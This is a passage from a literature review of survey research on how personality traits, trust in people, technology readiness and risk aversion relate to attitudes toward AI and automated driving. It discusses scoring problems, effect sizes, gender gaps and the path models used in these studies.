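Stein and colleagues found that conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to believe that secret groups are behind public events, predicted less favourable attitudes toward AI (β = −.22). It explained an additional 4 percentage points of variance after the other predictors. The Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism) together added less than one percentage point.

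In Park and Woo's Korean survey, personal innovativeness in information technology, a narrower trait related to technology readiness, was the most consistent predictor of attitudes toward AI. People who scored higher on it were more favourable on all four attitude measures. Once Park and Woo took innovativeness and prior use of AI into account, openness predicted only how functional people thought AI was. Much of the link between openness and attitudes toward AI may therefore come from an interest in new technology, which researchers can measure directly.

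### The 2025 and 2026 papers

Two recent studies using the GAAIS seem to contradict each other. In *GAAIS-J*, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) surveyed 3,689 Japanese adults in March 2025 and found that the negative subscale correlated −.22 with agreeableness and .14 with neuroticism. In *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 253 Chinese medical students between July and October 2025 and found corresponding correlations of .33 and −.26.

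The correlations have opposite signs but show the same result. Qi and colleagues reversed the negative items, as Schepman and Rodway do, so their positive correlation means that more agreeable students were more tolerant of AI's faults. Yamaguchi and colleagues evidently did not reverse them. In their data, scores on the negative items rise with distrust of AI (.40) and fall with trust in it (−.37), the opposite of what we would expect if high scores meant tolerance. In both countries, more agreeable people minded AI's drawbacks less, and more neurotic people minded them more.

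The correlation between the two parts of the scale is a quick check on the scoring. It should be positive if the researchers reversed the negative items, as in the UK (.48), and negative if they did not. *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, a Hungarian study by Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues (2025), reports a correlation of −.38. Without this check, summaries can mislead. Qi and colleagues write that neuroticism went with lower scores for "negative attitudes", and a reader who did not know the negative items were reversed would wrongly conclude that anxious students worry less about AI.

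The next table compares five surveys. A minus sign always means a less favourable attitude, so the signs for the Japanese negative part are reversed. Where there are two figures, the first is for the positive part of the GAAIS and the second is for tolerance of AI's drawbacks. The UK figures are regression weights and the others are correlations.

| Trait | UK, 2021 | US, published 2024 | Poland, 2023 | Japan, 2025 | China, medical students, 2025 |
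|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .10 / .05 | .14 | .06 | .16 / .04 | .37 / .25 |
| Conscientiousness | .04 / .18 | .08 | .00 | .17 / .10 | −.21 / .00 |
| Extraversion | −.22 / −.21 | .04 | .06 | .09 / .02 | −.03 / .01 |
| Agreeableness | −.01 / .13 | .22 | −.03 | .21 / .22 | .19 / .33 |
| Neuroticism | −.10 / .04 | −.07 | −.11 | −.17 / −.14 | −.04 / −.26 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues report the Japanese correlations inconsistently. Their text gives .30 for both openness and conscientiousness on the positive part, but their correlation table gives .16 and .17. The text and table agree on the direction for personality but differ in sign for education and the negative part. The lower figures appear above.

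The Polish column comes from 922 adults whom Talik surveyed in December 2023 with the AIAS-4, a four-item scale of general attitude to AI. Only neuroticism correlated significantly with attitude, at −.11. Talik measured each trait with two questions, and the reliabilities ranged from .45 to .68, low enough to hide a small relationship but not a large one. Correcting the openness correlation for the lowest reliability raises it only from .06 to about .09. Talik also removed 102 people as outliers, a tenth of the original sample, which may have weakened the correlations further. *The mediating role of positive orientation in the relationship between personality traits* (Talik, 2026) analyses the same 922 people, so it does not count as a replication.

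The Hungarian study included traits related to anxiety but not the Big Five. Its 704 participants were mostly women at universities. Those who were more afraid of their own anxiety symptoms had more negative attitudes toward AI (r = .19), as did those more prone to suspicion, magical thinking and odd perceptions (r = .30). Neither trait was strongly related to positive attitudes (r = −.05 and .04). The Chinese students showed the same pattern for neuroticism. Distress seems to make people see more danger in AI without reducing the benefits they see, although in Japan neuroticism was related to both.

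Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 people in the US in June 2023 about the large-scale effects of AI, including whether it might take over the world. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that agreeable people were more favourable toward AI, and neurotic and lonely people less so. Most participants disagreed with the catastrophic statements. A random half of the sample had talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes just before answering, so not all the answers reflect attitudes people already held.

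#### Comparing British and Arab samples

Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 Arab participants about their attitudes toward AI, varying whether they could opt out of it and whether other people had already accepted it. Agreeableness predicted more favourable attitudes in both groups, and neuroticism was associated with greater fear. Conscientiousness mattered more in the Arab sample and openness more in the UK sample. Personality mattered less than the researchers had expected.

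Rahman, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Traits vs. AI Attitudes, Ethics, and Well-Being*, report on samples of exactly the same sizes, which probably consist of the same people. This time the scenarios varied how much the AI did on its own and how critical its task was. Personality again had modest effects, which changed with the scenario. Agreeable people, for example, expected more benefit to their well-being from AI with little autonomy.

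A separate survey by Liebherr, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Users' Well-Being and the Role of Personal Factors*, had 281 British and 281 Arab participants. According to Dolan (2026), in *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence*, more neurotic people in both groups thought AI was worse for their well-being. Extraversion and conscientiousness predicted a favourable view only among the Arab participants, and agreeableness only among the British. The models explained 31% of the variance in the British sample and 47% in the Arab one, far more than in the other surveys. But they also included people's sense of control over their lives and their self-rated skill with AI, which was as strong a predictor as personality. The outcome measure also favours neuroticism as a predictor, because it includes how often people feel negative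 emotions when they think about AI, and people who often feel bad about most things will probably report feeling bad about AI as well.

### Why the surveys disagree

Correcting the scoring removes the conflict between the Japanese and Chinese results for agreeableness and neuroticism. It does not resolve the conflict over conscientiousness on the positive part of the scale, where no items are reverse-scored. The correlation there was .17 in Japan and −.21 in China, a difference of nearly six standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it either.

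Qi and colleagues suggest that conscientious medical students worry about clinical AI because they are careful and respect protocols. This is plausible for future doctors, but it doesn't fit the results well. Worry about clinical risk should appear in the negative part of the scale, where the correlation with conscientiousness was .00. Conscientious students were less impressed by AI's benefits but no more troubled by its faults. Perhaps they see AI as a way for classmates to avoid work, but no one has tested that.

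Student samples are otherwise a poor explanation for the disagreements. Students resemble one another more than adults in general do, and a narrow range of people normally weakens correlations. Qi and colleagues also excluded anyone with current mental health difficulties, which should have removed some of the most neurotic students. Yet their final models explained about a quarter of the variance in each part of the scale, more than in any other survey here that relied mainly on the Big Five. This is partly because they tested only traits that had already shown significant correlations and then chose among them with a stepwise procedure, which tends to inflate the variance explained. They also used a 60-item personality questionnaire, while the Japanese and Polish surveys used ten items.

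#### Correlated traits in one model

Agreeableness correlated only .19 with the Chinese students' positive attitudes but had a weight of .38 in the regression. The weight can exceed the correlation because agreeable people also tend to be conscientious, and in this sample conscientiousness worked in the opposite direction. If the two traits correlate at .50, which is an assumption but close to the .54 that Stein and colleagues found, the formula for two predictors gives agreeableness a weight of

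(.19 + .21 × .50) / (1 − .50²) = .39

The apparent effect of agreeableness doubles when agreeable students are compared with less agreeable ones who are equally conscientious. In the US data, holding other variables constant changed the sign for neuroticism, which had a correlation of −.07 with attitudes to AI but a weight of .10 in the full model. In Poland, agreeableness had no significant relationship with attitudes until Talik controlled for a generally positive outlook on life, and then the relationship became significantly negative. Correlations and weights are both valid, but they measure different things, and reviews often list them side by side.

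#### Small samples and many tests

A true correlation of .10 would reach significance in only about 41% of surveys with 300 people. Two such surveys could easily produce different results about whether a trait is related to attitudes toward AI, even if their populations are the same. The Japanese sample is large enough that a correlation of .04 is significant.

False positives are also likely. Comparing five traits with the two parts of the GAAIS takes ten tests. If the tests were independent and no trait had any effect, the chance of at least one result significant at the .05 level would be 40%. With four attitude measures, as in Korea, it would be 64%. The introvert finding from the UK is too strong to dismiss this way, since its p-value was below .001 on the positive part and .001 on the negative.

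#### Culture

Researchers often cite culture when their results differ from earlier ones, but collectivism doesn't explain the differences well. Qi and colleagues suggest that agreeableness matters in China because East Asian students grow up valuing cooperation, yet it also had a large weight in the US, which is not usually considered collectivist. Conscientiousness was associated with favourable views among Arab participants and unfavourable ones among Chinese students, although researchers describe both cultures as collectivist. Japan and China also had opposite results.

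The British and Arab comparisons are better evidence, because both groups answered the same questions. Still, a trait whose effect is significant in only one group may have much the same effect in both. With 281 people in each group, two correlations must differ by about .17 before the difference is significant. Sindermann and colleagues used the ATAI in China and Germany, and Rózsa and colleagues report that openness and agreeableness were associated with acceptance only in the Chinese sample. Culture may well change the effects of some traits, but the surveys do not yet show which ones or why.

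#### What people mean by "AI"

Both surveys in which extraverts were less favourable toward AI predate ChatGPT, and none of the later surveys repeats the result. A change in what people think of as AI could explain this. In July 2021, a British respondent might have thought of a self-service checkout or a film robot, but by 2025 many people would have thought of something they talk to. Introverts gain most if AI replaces a conversation with a cashier, but they have less reason to prefer it if AI is itself a conversation partner.

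The survey dates are almost the only evidence for this idea. The later surveys also differ in country, attitude scale and personality questionnaire, and openness shows no similar trend: its correlation was .06 in Poland in 2023 and .16 in Japan in 2025. Repeating the 2021 survey with the GAAIS and a similar group of British adults would be a cheap and fairly direct test.

### Which findings recur

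Agreeableness predicts attitudes toward AI more consistently than the other Big Five traits. Studies using three different attitude scales found that agreeable people were more favourable toward AI, or more tolerant of its faults, in the UK, the US, Japan, China and the Arab sample. Poland is the clearest exception, and the Korean results are mixed.

Neuroticism seemed unimportant in the early UK and US surveys, but in most later ones, more neurotic people viewed AI less favourably. These include the Polish survey, where neuroticism was the only Big Five trait related to attitudes. Neuroticism is more consistently associated with fear and concern about AI than with doubts about its benefits. Openness is associated with more favourable attitudes in every sample in the table, but often too weakly to be detected in a survey of ordinary size.

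Introverts liked AI more in the UK in 2021 and partly in Korea, but this pattern then failed to appear in the US, Poland, Japan and China, so it should not be treated as a general finding. The association between conscientiousness and attitudes toward AI has no consistent direction.

The evidence on distrust of corporations and on conspiracy mentality comes from one survey each, but both findings suggest that people judge AI partly by what they think of the institutions behind it. Experience with AI often correlates more strongly with attitudes than any Big Five trait does. How often people used AI correlated .48 with the positive subscale of the GAAIS among the 260 Hungarians who answered the question about use, and .31 in Japan. In Poland, self-rated knowledge of AI correlated .32 with attitudes. These correlations cannot show that experience improves attitudes, because people who like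 AI also have more reason to use it and learn about it.

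## Surveys of general technology attitudes, general trust and risk aversion

In Park and Woo's Korean survey, interest in trying new technology accounted for much of the link between openness and attitudes toward AI. Other narrow traits, such as readiness to trust people and dislike of risk, might do the same. These traits are more closely related to AI than the Big Five are, so they should predict responses to it better. But the close relation can also be a problem, because a questionnaire about technology may measure nearly the same thing as one about AI.

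### What the technology questionnaires ask

In 2000 the marketing researcher A. Parasuraman (not the Parasuraman of the complacency scale) published the Technology Readiness Index. Two of its four parts, optimism and innovativeness, raise a person's readiness, while discomfort and insecurity lower it. The same person can score high on both pairs, such as someone who buys new devices as soon as they appear but worries about what they do to people.

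Three other questionnaires measure similar attitudes. Neyer, Felber and Gebhardt developed a German scale of technology commitment. Franke, Attig and Wessel developed a nine-item scale of affinity for technology, and Agarwal and Prasad developed a four-item scale of personal innovativeness in information technology.

| Questionnaire | Part | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness | Optimism | Technology makes life better. |
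| | Innovativeness | I get new devices before my friends do. |
| | Discomfort | Ordinary people can't follow how these systems work. |
| | Insecurity | People depend too much on technology. |
| Technology commitment | Acceptance | I am curious about new technology. |
| | Competence | I am afraid of breaking new devices. (reversed) |
| | Control | Whether I succeed with technology is up to me. |
| Affinity for technology | Single score | I like to explore a system in detail. |
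| Personal innovativeness | Single score | I look for ways to try out new information technology. |

Many of these constructs overlap despite their different names. Personal innovativeness is close to the innovativeness part of technology readiness and the acceptance part of technology commitment. Discomfort is roughly the opposite of feeling competent. Affinity is more distinct because it concerns enjoyment of working out how a system behaves, which people who buy new devices early can lack.

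Optimism and insecurity are opinions about what technology does for people or to them, so they are attitudes rather than traits. Innovativeness and competence concern the respondent's own habits and skills. Replacing "technology" with "AI" in the optimism example above would produce an item that could go straight into an AI attitude scale. If a total readiness score predicts AI attitude, part of the correlation may come from this overlap, and reporting the four parts separately would show how much.

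### Readiness and ratings of AI in Germany and China

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) measured what they call technology readiness with some of the technology commitment items. Each of the 52 German and 60 Chinese participants saw 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years, such as flying aircraft or knowing a person's secrets. They rated each scenario's likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

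The Germans scored higher on readiness (4.51 against 4.06, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations) but gave the scenarios a lower overall value (−12 against +20). They also saw more risk and less benefit. It would be easy to conclude that readiness makes people warier of AI, but the correlations within each country give no support for that:

| Correlation of readiness with | Germany | China |
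|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | −.03 | −.01 |
| Perceived benefit | .28 | .16 |
| Overall value | .18 | .14 |

Within both samples, people with higher readiness rated the scenarios slightly more favourably, if there was any difference. Readiness was therefore not what made the German average lower. The two countries also differ in news media, trust in government and experience with AI, and people may judge their own readiness against the people around them. A comparison of two national averages is very weak evidence of how a trait works in individuals.

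Brauner and colleagues report none of these six correlations as significant. Their p-values are evidently corrected for multiple tests, since a correlation of .28 among 52 people would just reach significance if tested alone. The two correlations with overall value average about .16, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −.03 to .34. The study is therefore compatible with both no relationship and one stronger than most found for the Big Five. The researchers recruited participants through their personal networks, and most were young and highly educated, which probably narrowed the range of readiness and weakened the correlations.

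### Is an AI attitude just a technology attitude?

If people answer questions about AI by consulting their feelings about technology in general, an AI attitude scale is an expensive way of measuring something older scales already measured. A strong correlation between the two would support this view, but even identical attitudes would not produce a correlation of 1, because people answer any questionnaire somewhat inconsistently. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In Brauner and colleagues' data, these were .723 for readiness and .80 for the positive part of the GAAIS, so the ceiling is

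√(.723 × .80) = .76

A correlation of .70 between those two scales would therefore suggest that they measure nearly the same thing, and one of .30 would not.

In *Attitudes Toward Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, Grassini, Thorp and colleagues (2025) examined whether the same people hold both attitudes. Younger people and men were more favourable both to AI and to technology overall, as we would expect if the attitudes were the same. But the personality predictors differed, with openness predicting a positive attitude only toward AI and agreeableness predicting attitudes only toward technology.

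The personality results are weaker evidence than they look because, as with the British and Arab samples, a significant effect and a non-significant one may hardly differ in size. The lack of a link between agreeableness and AI attitude also conflicts with most of the Big Five surveys, where agreeableness was the most consistent predictor. The finding for openness is easier to believe, because AI is still new, while "technology" includes familiar things like washing machines, and curiosity has little to do with attitudes toward those.

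The German ratings also suggest that general attitude to AI includes something that readiness leaves out. The overall value that Germans gave the scenarios correlated .49 with scores on the positive part of the GAAIS, but .18 with readiness. In the Chinese sample, however, both correlations were small and nearly equal (.13 and .14).

General technology scales may miss part of what shapes attitudes toward AI, because they mostly measure whether people cope with devices and like having them. Objections to AI often concern surveillance, the replacement of human judgement, or the companies in charge, as the association with corporate distrust suggests. A programmer who builds her own computers can hold all of these objections. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that people tend to support AI that assists human experts, as in medical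 diagnosis, and to be more sceptical where it replaces judgement or threatens civil liberties. Comfort with technology cannot explain why the same person would accept AI in hospitals but oppose it in policing.

Attitudes toward AI and toward technology in general seem to overlap without being the same. The overlap is probably greatest for the benefits of AI, which resemble the benefits people expect of any new technology, and smallest for its dangers. For a convincing test, researchers would give one large sample both kinds of scale, remove items that differ between the scales by only a word, and check whether AI attitudes still predict responses to particular AI systems after controlling for technology attitudes.

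### Trusting people and trusting AI

Plausible theories disagree about whether people who trust others will also trust AI. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) contrasts two of them. One holds that people treat computers as social actors and apply the habits they use with each other, so trust in people should carry over to machines. The other holds that people think about artificial agents separately from humans. Trust in AI may also partly reflect disappointment with humans. Someone who expects officials to be biased or corrupt may prefer an algorithm, in which case less trust in people would go with more trust in AI.

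Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues (2023) reported that *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated*. They asked 90 young men in China eight questions about trust in other people, taken from a Big Five questionnaire. The men also rated the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" and their trust in eight products, including Siri, Google's self-driving car and four humanlike robots. Those who trusted one AI product tended to trust the others and AI in general. Trust in people had almost no correlation with either measure of trust in AI.

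A correlation of zero among 90 people has a 95% confidence interval from about −.21 to .21, so the result rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. It is consistent with Schepman and Rodway's British survey, in which general trust in people had a weight of .16 in predicting scores on the positive part of the GAAIS.

It is harder to reconcile with the work of Scholz and colleagues, who found a latent correlation of .45 between the propensities to trust people and machines. A fair comparison has to put back the random error that a latent correlation leaves out. With the reliabilities of Montag and colleagues' scales, .71 for trust in people and .93 for trust in AI products, a latent correlation of .45 should appear as

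.45 × √(.71 × .93) = .37

That is well outside the interval, so the small sample alone does not explain the disagreement.

The questionnaires may explain more of the difference between the two correlations. Scholz and colleagues' matching items are a sensible way to compare the two propensities, but people who tend to agree with statements, or to avoid the ends of a scale, will do so on both sets of items, which strengthens the correlation. Montag and colleagues used different questions and answer scales for people and AI, which removes most of that effect. Their sample, however, probably weakened the correlation. The men were about 23 on average, and the study excluded anyone with a current or past psychiatric disorder, so they may have varied less in trust than the general population.

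My reading of these studies as a set would be a weak positive link that shrinks as the question becomes more specific.

Trust in people was clearly associated with trust in machines in general and weakly associated with attitudes toward AI. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, it was associated with trust in a particular system in only one of the six comparisons. The matching principle would predict this order of strength.

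Montag and colleagues also scanned the men's brains. Men who trusted people more had slightly less grey matter in a set of regions that includes the thalamus and striatum, but trust in AI had no such association. The researchers treat this as a further sign that the two kinds of trust are separate. However, the association accounted for only about 6% of the variance and would not be statistically significant after correcting for the four sets of regions they tested.

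A near-zero correlation between trust in people and trust in AI can also hide opposite tendencies that cancel out. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which people more inclined to trust others also trusted automated systems more, and another in which people with little trust in others were more likely to trust AI because they thought it objective. They also cite research in which people from more corrupt countries had a stronger preference for algorithms over human decision-makers.

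In their Chinese and American samples, Zhang and colleagues found that people trusted AI less than they trusted those close to them, but more than they trusted distant others, chiefly strangers. These averages do not show whether people who are more trusting in general also trust AI more. Everyone could trust a chatbot less than a sister and more than a stranger, whether or not the most trusting people gave the chatbot the highest scores.

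### Risk aversion and the gender gap

Women tend to see more risk in AI than men do, and did so before ChatGPT was released. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that men saw significantly less risk than women in AI for medical diagnosis, in driverless cars and in AI generally. One proposed explanation is that women are more averse to risk of any kind, which would make them warier of a technology with uncertain effects.

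In a *PNAS Nexus* paper, which Hedrih (2026) summarises in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians from a volunteer panel run by the polling company YouGov. To measure risk aversion, they asked whether people would prefer $1,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $2,000. The two options are worth the same on average, so choosing the certain money suggests a dislike of risk.

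Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, both below the midpoint of the scale. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes women as about 11% more likely to think that the risks outweigh the benefits, but the 11% appears to be the relative difference between these averages, not a difference in likelihood. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is plausible for such a scale, a randomly chosen woman would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time.

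#### What risk aversion explains

More women than men chose the certain $1,000 over the gamble. Men and women who chose the gamble saw similar risk in AI, and the sexes differed clearly only among people who chose the certain money.

A larger share of risk-averse women can explain only part of why women rated AI riskier than men did, because risk-averse women and risk-averse men still gave different ratings. That part may be small. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of women and 60% of men chose the certain money, and that risk-averse people rated AI 0.8 points riskier than gamblers did. The difference in risk aversion would then produce a gap of only 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 points, compared with the observed gap of 0.49.

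The remaining gap among risk-averse people may come from the crude measure. It relies on a single choice, so it groups people who slightly prefer the certain money with people who would never gamble, and the women in that group may be more risk-averse than the men. Economists also disagree about how much men and women differ in risk aversion. The essay *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?* re-examines data from 28 articles and argues that the evidence is considerably more mixed than the usual conclusion suggests. It also warns against turning a difference between averages into a claim about women as a kind.

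Borwein and colleagues' other explanation is exposure to automation at work. Women hold many of the clerical and service jobs that automation threatens, and among people without a university degree, women's jobs were more exposed than men's. The researchers used education as their main measure of exposure, assuming that graduates can adapt more easily. Less educated people saw more risk in AI, but education is also correlated with income and familiarity with AI, so this is weak evidence that job exposure affects how much risk people see.

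#### The job-gain experiment

In a preregistered experiment, participants read about a company considering whether to adopt generative AI. The researchers varied the probability that doing so would produce a net gain in jobs, from 100% to 30%. When the gain was certain, men and women supported adoption about equally. At 30%, average support was 2.63 out of 5 among women and 2.98 among men.

Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gender gap seems to be about "aversion to uncertainty". The experiment shows that the odds of job gains affect women's support more than men's, and because the odds were randomly assigned, this is the strongest causal evidence in the study. However, lowering the probability from 100% to 30% makes the outcome worse as well as less certain, so women may simply care more about whether a company's AI creates jobs. A condition in which AI was certain not to create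 jobs would help separate the explanations. The gap should shrink again if women dislike uncertainty, and be widest if they give more weight to jobs. The experiment also varied the job odds, not anyone's risk aversion, so it cannot show that risk aversion itself causes scepticism.

#### Other explanations for the gap

Gender differences in worry about jobs are inconsistent. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* reports a survey of 1,151 people in which men were slightly more anxious than women about AI replacing jobs (2.95 against 2.83). Women scored higher on "technoparanoia" (3.49 against 3.27) and on fear of a machine revolt (3.10 against 2.95). All of these differences are small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation.

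The gap in use also depends on what people worry about. The table gives some figures from *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) for people who named a particular risk of AI.

| Risk named | Women who often use generative AI | Men who often use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 11.6% | 23.5% |
| Data privacy | 9.5% | 15.7% |
| Job displacement | 10.4% | 12.7% |
| Disinformation | 10.3% | 9.8% |

Among people worried about mental health, men were twice as likely as women to be frequent users. Among those worried about jobs, the gap was about two percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. General risk aversion should make women more cautious whatever the danger, so it does not explain this variation well.

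Women also reacted more negatively than men to chatbots that act like companions, where no one's job is at stake. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) had people in the US, the UK, India and Nigeria rate simulated conversations in which a chatbot acted like a companion, for example by validating the user's feelings or claiming a personal relationship. This behaviour lowered trust in the chatbot overall, and the effects were larger among women and older people.

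Familiarity with technology may also help explain the difference between men and women. In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, women reported more anxiety about AI than men, and less knowledge and use of it. Brauner and colleagues found that men scored considerably higher on technology readiness in their German sample (r = .46 with gender), but found no significant difference in their Chinese sample. In Borwein and colleagues' survey, women were six to seven percentage points more likely than men to say they did not know AI's benefits. The main comparison between men and women controlled for age, education and country but apparently not for technology readiness or use of AI, so some of the apparent risk aversion may be unfamiliarity.

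Risk aversion does not always reduce trust in automation. Zhang and colleagues cite findings in which people less inclined to seek risk trusted automated systems more. This makes sense if the automation looks like the safer choice. The effect of risk aversion would then depend on which option a person believes is dangerous. For example, a cautious driver may welcome automatic braking because it seems safer than braking unaided, but refuse a driverless taxi because she thinks a human driver is safer.

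## Models in which traits act through trust and technology attitudes

If anxious people trust automated cars less, they may be worried about the car itself, or they may avoid technology in general and so distrust a car they know little about. A simple correlation cannot show which explanation is right. Path models split such a relationship into steps. In most of the models in this field, broad traits shape narrower dispositions, which in turn shape trust in a particular system.

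The idea of levels comes from consumer psychology, where Mowen's 3M model (2000) arranges traits by how specific they are. Elemental traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, are the broadest. Situational traits apply to one area of life, such as dealing with technology. Surface traits, the narrowest, apply to one kind of product or activity, such as automated systems. Traits at each level should act mainly through those at the next, so extraversion could matter for trust in a car without being directly connected to cars.

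### How to read a path model

Researchers draw arrows from each variable to the ones they expect it to influence. The software then in effect runs a regression for each variable that has arrows pointing to it, using the variables those arrows come from as predictors. Researchers interpret the weights, called path coefficients, like β. Structural equation models do the same but also try to remove random error from the answers.

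Here is an invented example. The path from neuroticism to affinity for technology is −.30, and the path from affinity to trust in an automated car is .30. The indirect effect of neuroticism on trust is the product of the two:

−.30 × .30 = −.09

People one standard deviation above average on neuroticism would be .09 standard deviations lower in trust because they have less affinity for technology. If neuroticism also had a direct path of −.05 to trust, the total effect would be −.14. When a trait acts through several mediators, researchers multiply the path coefficients along each route and add up the products, which can cancel out if they have opposite signs.

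An indirect effect is the product of two estimates, so its uncertainty reflects the uncertainty in both. The 95% confidence interval around an indirect effect of −.09 would run from about −.15 to −.03 with 200 participants, but from about −.21 to .03 with 47, which includes zero. Researchers usually obtain these intervals by bootstrapping, which draws thousands of new samples from the original participants and recalculates the product each time.

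A path model also implies the correlations between its variables. Without a direct path between neuroticism and trust, the example model implies a correlation of −.09 between them. If the observed correlation were −.30, the model would fit badly. One common index of fit, the SRMR, measures the typical gap between implied and observed correlations and should be below about .08.

### The hierarchical model of trust in automated driving

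Kraus, Scholz and Baumann (2021) built the most developed model of this kind. It predicts dynamic learned trust, the trust that forms while a person uses a system, from dispositions on three levels:

| Level | Variables in the final model |
|---|---|
| Elemental | Extraversion, neuroticism, self-esteem |
| Situational | Affinity for technology, readiness to trust other people |
| Surface | Propensity to trust automation, acceptability of automated driving before use |

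The researchers used data from their first study to reduce a larger, exploratory model, then tested the reduced model in a second, independent sample. The reduced model fitted well in both studies and explained a large share of the differences in trust.

*Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, a paper on how people use technology to help them think, describes the main paths from personality to trust in automated driving. More neurotic people had less affinity for technology, and people with less affinity trusted automated driving less. More extraverted and agreeable people were more willing to trust others, and people who trusted others more also trusted automated driving more. Openness had no relationship with trust. Kraus, Scholz and Baumann do not list agreeableness among the traits their combined evidence supports, so its role is less certain than extraversion's.

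Because the effect of neuroticism is indirect, readers can form opposite impressions of it. *Examining the effect of personality on user acceptance of conditionally automated vehicles* (Nordhoff and Lehtonen, 2025) cites the same research as failing to confirm that neuroticism lowers trust. That description and the report of an indirect effect can both be correct if neuroticism affects trust only through other variables.

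Personality in the ordinary sense may contribute little to the large share of variance explained. Whether someone finds automated driving acceptable before trying it is an attitude toward the technology in question, and the propensity to trust automation is only slightly more general. These two predictors could explain much of the variation in trust even if extraversion and neuroticism explained almost none.

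The individual paths also need support from other research, and for extraversion that support is mixed. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* reports a study by Li and colleagues in which people higher in extraversion or openness trusted automated driving less.

A path model normally assumes that a trait has the same effect whatever a person's other traits are. McLeay, Olya and colleagues (2022) relaxed this assumption in *A Multi-Analytical Approach to Studying Customers Motivations*. They used Mowen's hierarchy to study adoption of fully driverless pods among 551 people in the US, and looked for combinations of traits as well as average effects. They identified four necessary traits and five combinations. On this view, someone low in one trait might still want to ride in a pod because of their mix of other traits.

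#### Which way do the arrows point?

The main objection to such models is that a good fit does not establish the direction of the arrows. In the invented example, neuroticism reduces affinity and affinity increases trust. This implies correlations of −.30 between neuroticism and affinity, .30 between affinity and trust, and −.09 between neuroticism and trust. Reversing both arrows, so that trust increases affinity and affinity reduces neuroticism, implies exactly the same correlations. So does making affinity a common cause of the other two. The three models therefore fit any one-off survey equally well, and a larger sample would not help to choose between them.

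An unmeasured cause, such as years of using reliable devices, can also produce an apparent path from affinity for technology to trust. In that case, teaching someone to enjoy technology would not necessarily raise their trust, even though affinity predicts it.

Defenders of these models reply that theory and common sense rule out many of the alternatives. Neuroticism exists long before someone first sits in an automated car, so trust in that car can hardly have caused it. Scholz, Kraus and Miller had participants answer their scale again a year later and found that the propensity to trust automation is also fairly stable. The hierarchical model also fitted a second sample, so its paths are unlikely to be chance findings from the first.

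This reply is strong for the paths that start from the elemental traits but much weaker for the later ones. Miller and colleagues describe trust and use as a feedback loop, in which a system's behavior changes how much people trust it. A good first ride might increase trust in the car, acceptance of automated driving and interest in technology all at once. Replicating the results would not rule out the reversed model, which implies the same correlations. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by randomly assigning some people to a course that increases their affinity for technology and seeing whether their trust rises. Measuring every variable several times over a year would be an easier but weaker test.

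### Anxiety as the link between self-esteem and trust

Kraus and colleagues ran a smaller study in a driving simulator at Ulm University, with some time between the measurements. They proposed that people who think poorly of themselves feel more anxious when facing an unfamiliar system and therefore trust it less.

The 47 participants first answered questions about depressive symptoms, self-esteem, self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to handle tasks) and locus of control (whether one sees events as within one's control). They also rated how tense and uneasy they felt at that moment. The researchers then explained the automated system, and participants practised in manual mode before driving with the system for about five minutes on a simulated motorway. The car overtook other vehicles and at one point prompted the driver to take over for road works. Half the participants also experienced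 a malfunction, as part of a separate experiment. Afterwards, all participants rated their trust on seven items from the Jian scale.

More anxious participants later trusted the system less (r = −.40). The table shows each trait's correlation with trust and its indirect effect through anxiety, estimated in a separate model for each trait.

| Trait | Correlation with trust | Indirect effect through anxiety | 95% confidence interval |
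|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | −.26 | −.19 | −.37 to −.01 |
| Self-esteem | .37 | .25 | .03 to .48 |
| Self-efficacy | .29 | .20 | .02 to .40 |
| External locus of control | −.22 | −.13 | −.36 to .01 |

Three of the four intervals only just exclude zero. Locus of control had no significant effect, but its estimates are not much smaller than those for depressive symptoms, and a sample of 47 is far too small to distinguish the two. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that locus of control may matter and that their sample may have been too small to show it. When all four traits were in one model, only self-esteem had a significant indirect effect (.18). The traits overlap, so this does not show that the others are irrelevant. Few of the participants were clinically depressed, so the study provides little evidence about people who are.

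Kraus and colleagues argue that no other order of the variables would make theoretical sense. They are right that trust in a system people had not yet used could not have caused the anxiety. But the participants rated their traits and their anxiety in the same sitting, so only theory supports placing traits before anxiety. They also rated their anxiety before the researchers described the automated system, so some of it may have been their usual state or a reaction to taking part in a study. Self-esteem alone accounted for 36% of the differences in anxiety, which is more than one would expect if anxiety were mainly a reaction to the car.

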